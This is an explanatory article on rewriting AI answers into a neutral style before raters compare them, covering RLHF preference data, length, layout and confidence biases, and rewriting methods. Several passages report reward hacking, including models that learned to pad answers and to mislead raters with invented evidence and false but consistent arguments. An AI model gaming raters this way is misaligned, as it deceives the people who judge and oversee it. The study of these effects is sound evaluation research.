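# Rewriting AI answers into a neutral style before people compare them

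## What does it mean to rewrite answers into a neutral style before comparison?

Companies that build AI chat models ask people, called raters, to compare the models' answers, and use the results to rank models and train new ones. A rater may prefer one of two candidate answers because it is correct, or because it is longer, tidier or more confidently worded. Neutral rewriting is meant to reduce the effect of these differences in style. Before the rater sees the answers, a person or a language model rewrites both in the same plain register, at about the same length and in the same format, while trying to preserve what they assert.

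Take a question with a known answer: at what temperature does water boil at 3,000 metres above sea level? Air pressure at that height averages about 70 kilopascals, against 101 at sea level. Water boils once its vapour pressure matches the pressure around it, which at 70 kilopascals happens at about 90 °C. Suppose that two models answer. Answer A looks like this:

> **Boiling Point of Water at 3,000 m**
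>
> **The answer:** Water boils at **96 °C**.
>
> **Why it happens:** The lower air pressure reduces the boiling point.

Answer B is a single line:

> roughly 90, it varies a bit with teh weather

Answer A is wrong by six degrees (96 °C would be about right at 1,200 metres). Answer B is right, and so is its aside, since a change in the weather can shift the air pressure by a kilopascal or two and the boiling point by a fraction of a degree. But a rater who doesn't know the physics and has only a minute to decide can find several reasons to pick A that are unrelated to the boiling point of water.

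### From one choice to a trained preference

A pairwise comparison is a judgment of which of two answers to the same prompt is better. Developers collect these judgments for reinforcement learning from human feedback. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) presents this process as an important tool for deploying current systems. Developers ask for comparisons because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer and because, as Lambert argues, telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than producing a good one. The rater usually marks a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", sometimes with a tie in the middle. Developers commonly reduce this rating to a label of "chosen" for one answer and "rejected" for the other. "Chosen" means only that the answer was judged better than the alternative, so an answer can be chosen even when both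 are wrong.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a large open collection of comparisons. Two different models from a pool of 17 answered each prompt, and three to five raters independently judged each pair of answers on a six-step scale, justifying their judgment in a sentence or two. Raters could search the web to check facts but could not use language models. Wang and colleagues then kept the three judgments that agreed best, discarded pairs where those three differed by more than two points, and averaged the judgments for each remaining pair. This left 40,476 comparisons. Pairs that averaged to a tie stayed in the published set but were not used in training.

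The filtering is careful, but it can only remove disagreement between raters, so a taste they all share stays in the data. If everyone who sees the boiling-water pair likes headings, they will all choose A, and the pair will pass the filters.

A collection of pairwise comparisons used to train or rank models is called preference data. The next step is to train a reward model on it: a model that gives any answer a score, so that developers need not ask a person about every answer. The usual method rests on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two answers to the same prompt. The predicted probability that a rater prefers A is

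P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The difference between two answers' scores determines the probability that a person will choose one over the other. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance, and a two-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer about an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Developers then use the reward model to train another model, which the public will use, to produce answers that score highly.

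This arithmetic doesn't include the reason an answer won. According to *Lecture 8* of the course that accompanies Lambert's book, a single score has to reflect honesty and helpfulness, but also tone, format, length, taste, and the interface the rater used. Suppose the raters chose A. The reward model now has one pair in which the winning answer has the headings, the bold type, the flat assertion and the wrong temperature, and a higher score for any of them would fit the label. Over thousands of pairs on other subjects, headings will come up constantly, while the figure of 96 °C will hardly ever come up again.

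*Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) explains more exactly how this happens. It concerns direct preference optimisation, which trains the answering model on the pairs without a separate reward model. It describes an analysis that divides the features of an answer into causal ones, which concern content, and spurious ones, which do not. Spurious features gain weight in two ways. If chosen answers have more of a feature on average, such as bold type, the model starts learning to favour that feature from the first training step. If a feature merely tends to accompany good content, it gets some of the credit for that content. The analysis assumes a simplified model, but its loss has the same logistic form as the formula above, so there is good reason to expect both effects in reward models too.

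Training can turn a slight preference in the data into a strong tendency in the model. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work by Eisenstein and colleagues in which training greatly amplified a slight skew towards length. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes how models end up padding their answers with repetition, elaborate formatting and empty phrases. Lambert gives a milder example, showing an open model called Tülu 3 answering the same question before and after preference training. The two answers contain similar information, but the later one is considerably longer and adds numbered lists and bold labels.

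*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) summarises research that found that raters favour lists, bold text, links and emojis. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, says that a rater may also reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. Neutral rewriting changes what raters see while they are forming a view, before they give a label.

### Where style ends and content begins

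The method assumes that a rewriter can change an answer's style without changing its content. Content here means everything the answer asserts: its facts, reasoning, qualifications and expressed confidence. Style means register, tone, length, word choice and layout, to the extent that these can change while the content stays the same.

Researchers in language technology have worked with a similar division for years under the name text style transfer. *From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text* (Troiano, Velutharambath and Klinger, 2021) defines content as what a text conveys and style as how it conveys it. It sets three criteria for a successful rewrite, which must show a different style, preserve the content, and read as if a person had written it. The content has to be similar "for some definition of 'similar'", and the paper's own example shows why this qualification is needed.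 The formal "Please, let us know of your needs" becomes the casual "What do you want?" Both ask for the same information, but a customer might reasonably read the second as impatient.

Four features of ordinary answers cause most of the trouble: hedges, ordering, emphasis and worked detail.

Hedges are the hardest of them to classify. *Who Wrote It Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of who contributed the insights in peer reviews, used a rewriting instruction that required all of a critique's content to be kept but, a few lines later, banned modal hedges such as "may" and "might". That instruction treats hedges as mannerisms. In Answer B, however, "roughly" accurately describes how precise the figure is, so it is content under the definition above, and a rewrite without it claims more than the original did. People also hedge out of habit or politeness in the same words, so a rewriter has to guess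 which kind of hedge it is reading.

People disagree less about whether ordering is style or content, but it still depends on the text. *Text Style Transfer* (2024), an introductory overview, counts the organisation of paragraphs as part of style. That is often fair for an essay on the causes of a war, but in instructions for replacing a light switch, the most important information is when to turn off the power.

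Likewise, bold type can be decoration, as on "96 °C", or it can show readers which sentence matters most, as on "do not take with alcohol". Writers also create emphasis by choosing what to dwell on. In *The Status of Style*, the philosopher Goodman (1975) imagines two historians of the same period, one of whom writes about battles and the other about social change. He counts this as a difference of style, although the historians differ only in what they say.

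*Contextualizing Variation in Text Style Transfer Datasets* (2021) separates two ways a change of style can do damage. It can alter the meaning, as when a rewriter turns a negative review into a positive one, or it can keep the meaning but lose detail, as often happens when someone rewrites expert prose for lay readers. Answer A's sentence about air pressure is at risk of the second kind of damage. It counts as content because it is reasoning, but a rewriter with a strict word limit would cut it first.

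Goodman argues that style can be distinguished from content even without perfect synonyms. He is answering the critic Graham Hough, who asked whether each different way of saying something is not in fact the saying of a different thing. If it is, no rewrite preserves content. Goodman replies that the distinction only requires that what someone says can vary independently of how they say it, and that there are very different ways of saying very nearly the same thing. That seems right, and it is enough to make neutral rewriting possible in principle, but it doesn't show that any particular rewrite preserves content. Very nearly the same meaning is close enough for two versions of an essay, but much less adequate when the two answers being compared differ by only one number and one adverb.

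Another objection is that style deserves some of the credit it gets. Lambert holds that style is "intertwined with what the information is" and that readers get value from it. Someone who agrees with him can still want to know which of two answers is correct before asking which is more pleasant to read.

### The procedure, and the boiling-water answers after it

In outline the procedure has six steps.

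1. Two models, or one model run twice, produce candidate answers to the same prompt.
2. One rewriter, either a person or a language model, receives both answers. Two rewriters would bring two sets of habits and create a new difference in style.
3. The rewriter applies one written specification to both answers. It fixes the register, the length and the format, and ideally it also settles what to do with hedges, ordering, emphasis and worked detail.
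4. Someone checks each neutral rewrite against its original for anything that the rewriter added, dropped or corrected. A rewrite that fails goes back, or the pair leaves the study.
5. A rater who has not seen the originals compares the two neutral rewrites.
6. The researchers record the label and keep both versions of each answer, since they must still decide which version the label will be attached to in training.

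The same steps work when an LLM judge, a language model prompted to compare answers, takes the rater's place. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) studied self-preference, the tendency of such judges to favour their own answers, by having DeepSeek-V3 rewrite two other models' answers into a single style before LLM judges assessed them. The target styles were "attractive" and "humorous", so the rewrites were uniform but not neutral.

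Now apply the procedure to the water. The specification might ask for two plain sentences of about fifteen words in all, with no headings or bold type, and with every qualification kept. Answer A becomes:

> At 3,000 metres, water boils at 96 °C. The lower air pressure reduces the boiling point.

And Answer B becomes:

> At 3,000 metres, water boils at roughly 90 °C. The temperature varies a little with the weather.

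The rewriter removed the headings, bold type and typing error, and the two texts are now within a word of each other in length. The wrong figure remains, because changing 96 to 90 would have improved the answer but ruined the comparison. The rater would have been judging the rewriter's accuracy instead of the model's. The rewriter did interpret Answer B slightly by adding the unit, Celsius, which the original never mentioned. Hardly anyone would object to that here, but in an answer about drug doses, supplying a missing unit could hide a serious error.

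Anyone who uses the method has to answer three questions, the first of which is whether the rewrite removed the style cue. In this pair, the layout no longer favours A, but A still states its figure without qualification, while B gives an approximate one. A rater who likes certainty may still prefer A, and the rewriter cannot remove that cue without changing what A asserts.

The second question is whether the content is intact. This needs its own check because a rewriter can remove all differences in style and still change the content. If both answers had been rewritten as "Water boils below 100 °C at that height", the rewriter would have removed their disagreement along with their differences in style.

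Finally, rewriting does not necessarily make the judgment more accurate. A faithful pair of rewrites removes a bad reason for choosing A without supplying a good reason for choosing B. With nothing else to go on, a rater who can look up the boiling point may be more inclined to do so, but one who cannot may simply guess between the two numbers.

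## How strongly do wording, length and layout sway human raters?

A clean test of how strongly style sways raters would write one answer in two styles, show both to many people, and count which version they choose. Few studies do exactly that with people. The test is much easier to run with LLM judges, since a model can compare a thousand pairs for a few dollars. But people and LLM judges can have quite different preferences, so a result for one is weak evidence about the other.

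### Factual errors against short and ungrammatical answers

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, built a set of machine-written answers that were deliberately made factually wrong, ungrammatical or too short. Crowd workers, experts and LLM judges compared the answers, and Wu and Aji converted the results into Elo ratings, the chess system in which a win earns more points against a stronger opponent. Answers with factual errors earned higher ratings than answers that were too short or ungrammatical. Answer B in the boiling-water pair has both of the lower-rated flaws, since it is a single line with a typing error.

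The result for grammar is more worrying than the result for length. Grammatical slips rarely change what an answer asserts, so an evaluation shouldn't penalize them more than false statements. A rater could reasonably mark down a very short answer, since it may have left out something the reader needed. The main finding also covers people and LLM judges together, so it doesn't give a figure for people alone.

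Wu and Aji tried to fix this by having raters judge several qualities separately instead of giving one overall verdict, but the crowd workers' evaluations did not improve significantly. One plausible reason is that many of them had never noticed the factual errors. Checking a date takes longer than spotting bad grammar, and rating accuracy separately doesn't make the check any quicker.

Another possible reason is that a rater's general impression of an answer affects its accuracy score. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) included some answers that a model had written for a different prompt. Crowd workers marked these irrelevant answers as containing more factual errors, even though their facts were no worse. In the same study, one group of people marked specific errors while another gave overall scores, and factual errors lowered the overall score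 much less than a refusal to answer did.

### Length

The most informative recent evidence on length comes from *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study with 51 practising lawyers who had a median of ten years' experience. Claude Opus 4.6 produced work for 30 legal tasks, such as drafting questions for a first client interview or revising an indemnification clause. Different prompts asked for more or less depth, precision, completeness, clarity, judgment and nuance, to produce three levels of quality labelled excellent, good and intermediate. Across 1,530 pairwise comparisons, the lawyers picked the output from the higher level 66.9% of the time.

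The lawyers' apparent expertise may reflect a preference for length, because the better outputs were also longer. An excellent output was typically about twice as long as an intermediate one. Someone who knew no law and always picked the longer document would have matched the intended order 99.3% of the time, far more often than the lawyers did.

Yang and colleagues therefore brought back 12 of the lawyers to judge some of their pairs again with the lengths reversed. The researchers kept the excellent output and had the model write a new intermediate one, using the same quality prompt plus a word target. The new version was longer than the excellent output by about as much as the old one had been shorter. For example, if the excellent output had 1,000 words and the old intermediate one had 600, the target for the new one would be 1,400. Over 300 matched comparisons, the lawyers went from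 choosing the excellent output 70.3% of the time to choosing it 43.7% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is wide, from 11 to 41 percentage points, but excludes zero.

How much of the original preference was about length? Yang and colleagues answer with a small model. Let L be the advantage, in percentage points, that an output gets from being the longer of the two, and let Q be the advantage that the excellent output gets from everything else. Then

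before the reversal: 50 + Q + L = 70.3

after the reversal: 50 + Q − L = 43.7

Solving these gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0. In this model, length accounts for about 66% of the lawyers' original preference, which was 20.3 points above chance. If both outputs had been the same length, the model predicts that the lawyers would have picked the excellent one only 57% of the time.

The calculation assumes that the reversal changed only the sign of L. For that to hold, being longer must help the excellent output exactly as much as being shorter hurts it, and the new version of the weaker output must be as good as the old one apart from its length. The assumption about quality is hard to believe, because a model with 1,400 words to fill instead of 600 will probably use some of them for additional analysis. If this analysis closed the real gap in quality by five points, the same two percentages would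 give L = 10.8 and Q = 9.5, and length's share would drop to 53%. If the extra words were padding that widened the gap by five points, the share would rise to 78%. Sampling error adds to the uncertainty. Based on the published interval, length's share could be anywhere from about 44% to 94%.

This is why Yang and colleagues describe the 66% as associated with length but don't call all of it bias. Good legal work often means covering edge cases, which takes words. A lawyer who prefers the longer memo because it deals with an awkward exception is judging the content. The experiment can't distinguish that lawyer from one who saw more pages and assumed more effort.

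In the original comparisons, lawyers picked the higher-quality output 64.0% of the time when the two differed by fewer than about 340 words and 65.7% when they differed by more than about 960, with no clear trend in between. So the lawyers may have responded to which document was longer and not to how much longer it was. If so, halving the difference in length when rewriting may achieve very little, although a gap too small to notice presumably stops mattering.

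An answer's length can affect how well people spot its errors, as well as how much they like it. Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, asked 24 people in professional jobs to judge whether a model's answers to 15 critical-thinking questions were correct. In seven of the answers, the researchers had put a wrong conclusion after the original reasoning. The study estimated that participants rejected these flawed answers 54% of the time when the answers were medium-length, but only 25% when they were short and 31% when they were long.

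The evidence for that pattern is weak. There were only seven flawed answers, with two or three in each of the three length bands, so one unusually hard question could produce much of the difference. The confidence intervals for short and medium answers also overlap, and the longest answer was only 150 words. A more dependable finding is that participants judged wrong answers much less accurately than right ones, which they accepted between 71% and 81% of the time.

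### Layout

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) ran an almost clean test of layout, though on a tiny scale. The study mainly concerned LLM judges and used pairs in which a model had written the same content once in plain prose and once in markdown, a simple markup for headings, bullet points and bold type. As a check, Soumik and one volunteer read 30 of these pairs in random order, with the markdown displayed as formatted text, and chose the version they would rather read and use. Five LLM judges compared the same pairs.

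| Rater | Chose markdown | Chose prose |
|---|---|---|
| Two people together | 57% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 83% | 17% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 73% | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 40% |

Four of the five model judges chose markdown far more often than the two people did, while the fifth, GPT-4o, came close to the human rate. Llama's 73% understates its preference for markdown, because it hardly ever chose prose. The experiments ran from April to June 2025, and newer models have since overtaken the ones tested.

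The human figure comes from 60 verdicts, and Soumik gives it a margin of about 13 points either way, so the true rate could be anywhere from 44% to 70%. That range includes both no preference and a fairly strong one for markdown. Even the top of it is below the rates of the four judges that favoured markdown most. But the margin assumes 60 independent verdicts, and these came from only two people, too few to show how much taste varies among raters. One chose markdown 63% of the time and the other 50%, and they agreed on 53% of the pairs, about as often as they would by chance.

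The check also couldn't be fully blind. One of the two readers had designed the study, and random ordering can't hide which version has bullet points. A third volunteer picked "Response 1" all 30 times, and Soumik excluded those answers. The check is decent evidence that some LLM judges favor markdown more than these two readers do. It provides almost no evidence about how strongly crowd workers or professional raters favor it, and it doesn't contradict the earlier research that found people like lists and bold text.

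### Confidence and tone

Older experiments by Hosking and colleagues bear directly on Answer A's unhedged "96 °C". The researchers instructed a model to respond cautiously in some cases, as if it didn't know the topic, and authoritatively and persuasively in others. Crowd workers, who never saw the instructions, marked factual errors in the answers. To estimate how many errors were really there, the researchers also checked a sample themselves, with 300 examples for each type of error.

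Crowd workers missed factual errors in general, and missed more in assertive answers. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong, so the crowd workers seem to have mistaken hedging for inaccuracy. Complex language had no significant effect on how many factual errors they reported.

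The model wrote a new answer under each instruction, so the content could differ as well as the style, and the researchers' own annotations are an imperfect standard for comparison. More assertive answers also received higher overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68, but Hosking and colleagues point out that they can't tell which causes which, since good answers may sound more assured.

Even so, this is an awkward finding for neutral rewriting, which has to leave an answer's stated confidence as it is.

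Training on human approval can make this weakness worse. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared human judgments of a model's answers before and after such training. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Raters who could see the argument had three minutes to decide whether the choice was right. In another task, they had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked. For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models. One was trained on human evaluations of similar arguments, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors choose between two models' answers. The site's operators later added a statistical correction for style.

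After training, raters approved the reading answers 6 to 9 percentage points more often and the programs 14 points more often, while the share of correct answers barely changed. Approval of wrong reading answers rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with the other. In the worst case, raters were wrong in 58.5% of their judgments, which is worse than random guessing.

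These are large effects on people, but they don't show how much style matters. Wen and colleagues found that the trained model had learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and with consistent but untrue arguments, all of which are content. A careful rewriter would keep an invented quotation, and the rater would be just as likely to believe it.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that people relied more on an AI system's predictions when an explanation came with them. Much of the increase came from cases where the prediction was wrong, though overall accuracy didn't meaningfully change. An explanation gives the reader new reasons as well as new wording, so here too the extra reliance could come from either.

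*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) comes closer to isolating tone. Its experiment, with roughly 400 participants, made an assistant's answers warmer without making them longer, but the warmer answers were also easier to read, so tone and readability changed together. Neither length nor readability predicted how much the answers persuaded people. This is only weak evidence against an effect of length, because the experiment's other change, fitting answers to the user's context, added just 21 words on average, while the documents the lawyers compared could differ by a thousand words or more.

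Readers can also like a neutral tone for its own sake. In *Communication styles and reader preferences of LLM- and human-authored COVID-19 information explanations* (2025), people compared fact-checking articles without knowing that a model had written some of them. Those who preferred the model's articles praised their clear organisation and calm tone, and described some of the human-written ones as angry or accusatory. They also complained about poor sources, so style wasn't their only reason. If readers find plain, calm prose attractive, rewriting both answers in a neutral style makes both more appealing, and the answer that started out angry gains the most.

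### Which cues have human evidence behind them

Experiments with people support an effect of both length and stated confidence on ratings, although in each case the content could change along with the cue. The evidence on grammar pools ratings from people and LLM judges. People prefer markdown, but it is uncertain how strongly, and the preferences above 80% or 90% come only from LLM judges.

The cleanest test of length also used only LLM judges. Soumik had a model expand short answers to nearly three times their length without adding new facts, and scored each judge from −1, for always choosing the shorter version, to +1, for always choosing the longer. Llama 3.3-70B and the two Gemini models favoured the longer version, with scores between 0.24 and 0.44. GPT-4o scored close to zero, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured the shorter version, at −0.12. No people judged those pairs, so the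 test doesn't show whether human raters reward padding. Soumik also didn't test formal against casual wording, on people or on models, though it is one of the plainest differences between the two boiling-water answers.

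## How is a neutral rewrite produced?

Rewriting can range from deleting a few asterisks to writing a new text around a single claim. Heavier rewriting removes more of the style but is more likely to change the content.

### Stripping the markup

The lightest method needs no judgment at all. A short program deletes the symbols that produce headings, bullet points and bold type, and leaves every word where it was. It can't add a claim or drop a hedge. Answer A from the boiling-water pair would come out like this:

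At 3,000 m, water boils at 96 °C because the lower air pressure reduces the boiling point.

Answer A keeps its title and labels, so it still looks more organised than Answer B, which had no markup to remove and still contains the typo "teh". Register, length and order are also unchanged.

*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a slightly heavier rewrite, used on a public site where researchers ask questions about scientific literature and vote between two models' answers. The site, which has collected 20,832 votes, tells the models to write plain text. It then passes each answer to GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, which removes any remaining markup, puts citations into numbered brackets at the end of each sentence, and changes as little else as possible.

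Even the rule about citations can affect content. If a rewrite moves both citations in "Smith found a benefit [1], but Lee found none [2]" to the end of the sentence, readers can no longer tell which paper supports which finding. That could matter on this site, because Zhao and colleagues found that voters favoured answers whose citations supported their claims.

Zhao and colleagues did not equalise length in the clean-up, and longer answers still did better. When they added length to the Bradley-Terry model of the votes, its coefficient was 0.141, compared with 0.25 for Chatbot Arena. A coefficient of zero would mean no association. They interpret the lower figure as a sign of reduced length bias. That may be right, but it could also reflect a difference in voters, since theirs were researchers reading about their own subjects.

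Some differences in format may not be worth removing. *Search Arena* (2025) describes a similar site for models that search the web. The site randomly displayed citations in either a standard format or the model provider's own, and the citation style had no significant effect on users' preferences or on the rankings. Randomising a feature in this way is an easy way to test whether it needs standardising.

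### Fitting answers to a template

A template also fixes which parts an answer has and their order. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) has the fullest application with human readers. It compared research proposals by a language model with those by experts in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text.

Si and colleagues paid 49 researchers $300 each to write a proposal, with $1,000 bonuses for the best five. A system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote proposals on the same topics. Reviewers then saw 49 proposals in each of three conditions: the researchers' own, the AI proposals that the system ranked highest, and AI proposals that Si picked by hand. The two AI sets had 17 proposals in common. The 79 reviewers wrote 298 reviews, scoring proposals from 1 to 10 for novelty, excitement, feasibility, expected effectiveness and overall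 quality. They scored proposals individually instead of choosing between pairs, but style could mislead them in much the same way.

Si and colleagues worried that people might write in a more engaging, informal tone, or might signal quality by adding examples and practical details. So they gave the researchers and the system the same worked example and the same template, which drew on guidelines for grant applications. It had seven fields:

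1. Title: the main research question, stated concisely.
2. Problem statement: what the problem is and why it matters.
3. Motivation: why existing methods fall short and why the new one should do better.
4. Proposed method: how it works, with all the essential steps.
5. Step-by-step experiment plan: the data, models, measures and example prompts.
6. Test case examples: at least one case where an existing method fails and one where the new method succeeds.
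7. Fallback plan: what to do if the method doesn't work.

Because the authors filled in the template themselves, nobody had to supply a missing part later. Fitting a finished answer to a template is harder. If the template includes a fallback plan and the answer has none, the rewriter must either leave a visible gap or invent a plan.

A language model then rewrote the proposals one at a time. For each one, it received an example in the template's format and a prompt that told it to edit only wording and formatting. It had to replace informal phrases with vocabulary like the template's, number the sections, indent the bullet points consistently and condense the fallback plan into one paragraph, while keeping every example, data source and bracketed clarification. The prompt called each proposal a student's idea, so it did not reveal which ones a machine had written.

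Si and colleagues also used the same prompt to change some content. They told the model to delete citations that consisted only of a number, and to replace any version of Claude or LLaMA with the latest one, although they had just told it not to rename models. Perhaps they didn't want a dated model name to make a good idea look stale. But a neutral rewrite is supposed to avoid small corrections like this substitution. A researcher might choose an older model deliberately because its weaknesses are well known, and reviewers would then be judging a different experiment.

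Si and colleagues tested the result by asking experts to tell the AI proposals from the human ones. The experts were right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. This is encouraging, but they describe the test as small-scale. If the test had 20 judgments, a score of 50% would be compatible with a true accuracy from about 27% to 73%.

Style may also affect reviewers who cannot identify the author. The AI proposals averaged 1,186 words and the human ones 902. The rewriting prompt set no length limit and banned dropping details, so rewriting probably did not close this gap. If the gap remained, some reviewers may have found the longer proposals more thorough without suspecting that a model wrote them.

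Si also checked every human proposal by hand to make sure the rewrite had preserved all of its content. This guards against the most obvious unfairness, which is marking experts down for errors the rewriter introduced. But the check did not cover the AI proposals. If the rewriter had filled a gap in one of them, reviewers would have credited the rewriter's idea to the AI that wrote the proposal. The rewriter might also have removed details. Reviewers criticised some AI proposals as vague about implementation, and only a comparison with the originals could show whether they were vague before the rewrite. The check also relied on one person, who knew which proposals were human and had disclosed an expectation that the AI would win. A second checker who didn't know the sources would have made it more convincing.

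Reviewers gave the system's top-ranked ideas an average of 5.64 for novelty, against 4.84 for the experts' ideas, and the difference in feasibility was not significant. All three sets of ideas went through the rewriter, so these scores don't measure the effect of the rewriting. A later study examined whether the reviewers were right about the ideas by having researchers carry them out.

### Paraphrasing into a set register

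A paraphrase rewords every sentence. Tone, word choice, sentence structure and spelling can all change, and only the claims are meant to stay the same. Si and colleagues use a little paraphrasing when they ask the rewriter to formalise casual phrases, but they also ask it to avoid big changes to the description of the method. A full paraphrase has no such limit, so it can hide more of the original style but also introduce more mistakes.

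A rewriter can test computer code for mistakes introduced by the rewrite. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, rewrote programs in a different style and required each new version to match the original on every test case supplied with the problem. Prose can't be run, so a paraphrase needs other tests of whether it kept the original content.

### Fixing the length

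The paraphrase can also be given a word limit. Length is one of the cues with the best human evidence, yet neither Si and colleagues nor Zhao and colleagues fixed it. There is good reason to hesitate, because an answer's length depends on how many claims it makes and how many words it uses for each, and a rewriter can change only the words per claim without changing the content.

Suppose one answer makes twelve claims, the other makes six, and the limit is 90 words. At fifteen words per claim, the answer with six claims fits, but the other needs 180 words. The rewriter could cut half of the longer answer's claims, but these may be what made it better. It could shorten each claim to seven or eight words, but would probably drop the qualifications first. Or it could raise the limit to 180 words and pad the shorter answer, which would then be long-winded or contain sentences that weren't in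 the original.

A rewriter would have had to cut 24% of the text of the AI research proposals to bring them down to the average length of the human ones. The cuts might have removed experimental detail that reviewers needed to judge feasibility, as well as padding.

A better rule is probably to use the same number of words per claim in both rewrites and let the total lengths differ, so that one is longer only if it makes more claims. This won't help if a rater just picks the longer text, as the lawyers in the previous section may have done. Researchers who want equal totals can discard pairs that can't be rewritten to the same length, but they will lose the comparisons in which one answer is much more complete than the other. They should report how many pairs they discard.

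### Putting both answers in one frame

The most drastic method uses the same text for both answers and changes only the words on which they disagree. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) developed such a method in *Fairness or Fluency?* while studying why LLM judges tend to favour answers in English. One possible explanation was perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model. An exam-style answer can have high perplexity simply because its phrasing differs from what the model would generate, so the researchers wanted to remove the effect of phrasing before measuring anything.

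Zhou and colleagues first asked the model the question without showing it either candidate answer, to get a reply in its natural style. They then gave GPT-4.1 the question, that reply, and the correct and incorrect answers from a multiple-choice test, and asked it to write two responses in the style of the reply. The two responses had to be identical except for the essence of each answer, which GPT-4.1 had to enclose in tags. Finally, they removed the tags and computed the perplexity of the words that had been inside them.

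In the prompt's example, the question asks whether two statements are true. Both responses use the wording "The first statement is" and "The second statement is", in the same order and with the same bold type, but one completes both sentences with "true" and the other with "false".

Zhou and colleagues used these texts only to measure perplexity and did not show them to raters. Using a shared frame for neutral rewrites would remove nearly every difference in style, because the two versions would be identical except for the marked words.

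But the frame can still give the answer away. In one of their examples, the question is what it means to call an action "intrinsically permissible". The correct answer is that the action is permissible apart from its effects, and the incorrect one is that it is permissible only because of its effects. The model's natural reply ended with "regardless of its consequences", and GPT-4.1 kept this phrase in the frame. The incorrect response therefore contained both "only because of its effects" and "regardless of its consequences", so a rater could reject it for contradicting itself without knowing any ethics.

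The prompt included instructions to look for this problem and remove any part of the frame that revealed the answer, but GPT-4.1's self-check failed in this case. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that there were too many texts to verify by hand.

A shared frame also discards a lot. For the boiling-water pair, it would produce "At 3,000 metres, water boils at 96 °C" and "At 3,000 metres, water boils at roughly 90 °C", losing Answer A's explanation and Answer B's remark about the weather. This may be acceptable if the study is only about the number. A shared frame wouldn't work for two research proposals, which may have no sentence in common to build it from.

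### Who rewrites, and what they see

Both answers should go through the rewriter, even if one of them already looks neutral, so that both pick up the same habits.

Mahbub and Feng provide some evidence on this, though only from LLM judges. Five models answered multiple-choice questions about long passages and then judged pairs of answers that included one of their own. When the judge's own answer was wrong and the other was right, judges chose their own less often if a separate model had replaced two words in it with synonyms. They chose their own more often if they had paraphrased only the other answer, so that both were in the judge's style.

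Mahbub and Feng argue that, with the stylistic differences removed, the judge chose the answer it agreed with, which was usually its own. That is plausible, but the two experiments differed in several ways. One changed two words while the other changed whole sentences, and they also altered different answers and used different rewriters. Human raters confirmed on 500 examples that the synonyms had not affected quality, but a clumsy paraphrase of the rival answer could have made the judge's own look better. The results are therefore a good reason to avoid one-sided rewriting by an interested party, but they don't show which part of that arrangement caused the problem.

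The safest rewriter is therefore a model that neither wrote one of the answers nor will judge them. Mahbub and Feng chose their synonym-swapping model from outside the group of judges for this reason. On Zhao and colleagues' site, GPT-4.1 is both the rewriter and one of the competitors. Its own answers may need fewer edits, or its edits may make other answers sound more like its own. The instruction to make minimal changes limits both effects, but a third model would have no answers of its own in the comparison. Its style may still be closer to one competitor's than another's.

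Showing the rewriter the question can help when an answer is incomplete on its own. Answer B's "roughly 90" isn't a sentence, and it is clear only from the question that it refers to water at 3,000 metres. Zhao and colleagues' rewriter is given the question, while Si and colleagues' rewriter didn't need one because each proposal stated its own problem. The risk is that a model given the question may also be able to answer it, and may correct a wrong figure, such as by changing 96 to 90. A person comparing the figures before and after would quickly catch this.

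Showing the rewriter the other answer is riskier. It would help in matching length and vocabulary, and a shared frame is impossible without it. But the rewriter could also copy a qualification from one answer into the other, or smooth over the disagreement that the rater is supposed to judge. For most purposes, it seems better to rewrite each answer separately with the same rewriter and specification, as Zhao and colleagues and Si and colleagues did. The shared specification can still make the answers match in most respects.

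### A short specification

For brief factual answers, a specification might read:

1. Write plain, complete sentences. Remove headings, labels, bullet points, bold type and emojis, and correct obvious spelling mistakes. If bold type marks a warning, begin that sentence with "Warning:".
2. If a heading or label contains information, move it into the next sentence.
3. Give each claim its own sentence of no more than twelve words, in the original order. If a claim will not fit, keep it whole and flag it.
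4. Keep every figure, reason, worked step and qualification, including words such as "roughly". Do not correct or add anything, except as rule 5 allows.
5. Use the question only to complete a fragment or to supply a unit that could not be anything else. List each addition.

These rules produce the same two rewrites of the boiling-water answers as in the first section, but now a checker can trace each change to a rule.

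| Original wording | Neutral rewrite | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| A: title, "Boiling Point of Water at 3,000 m" | "At 3,000 metres," | 2: the title states the altitude |
| A: "The answer: Water boils at 96 °C." | "water boils at 96 °C." | 1 and 4: the label goes, the wrong figure stays |
| A: "Why it happens: The lower air pressure reduces the boiling point." | "The lower air pressure reduces the boiling point." | 1: the label goes |
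| B: "roughly 90" | "At 3,000 metres, water boils at roughly 90 °C." | 4 and 5: the hedge stays, the question completes the fragment |
| B: "it varies a bit with teh weather" | "The temperature varies a little with the weather." | 1: plain wording and correct spelling |

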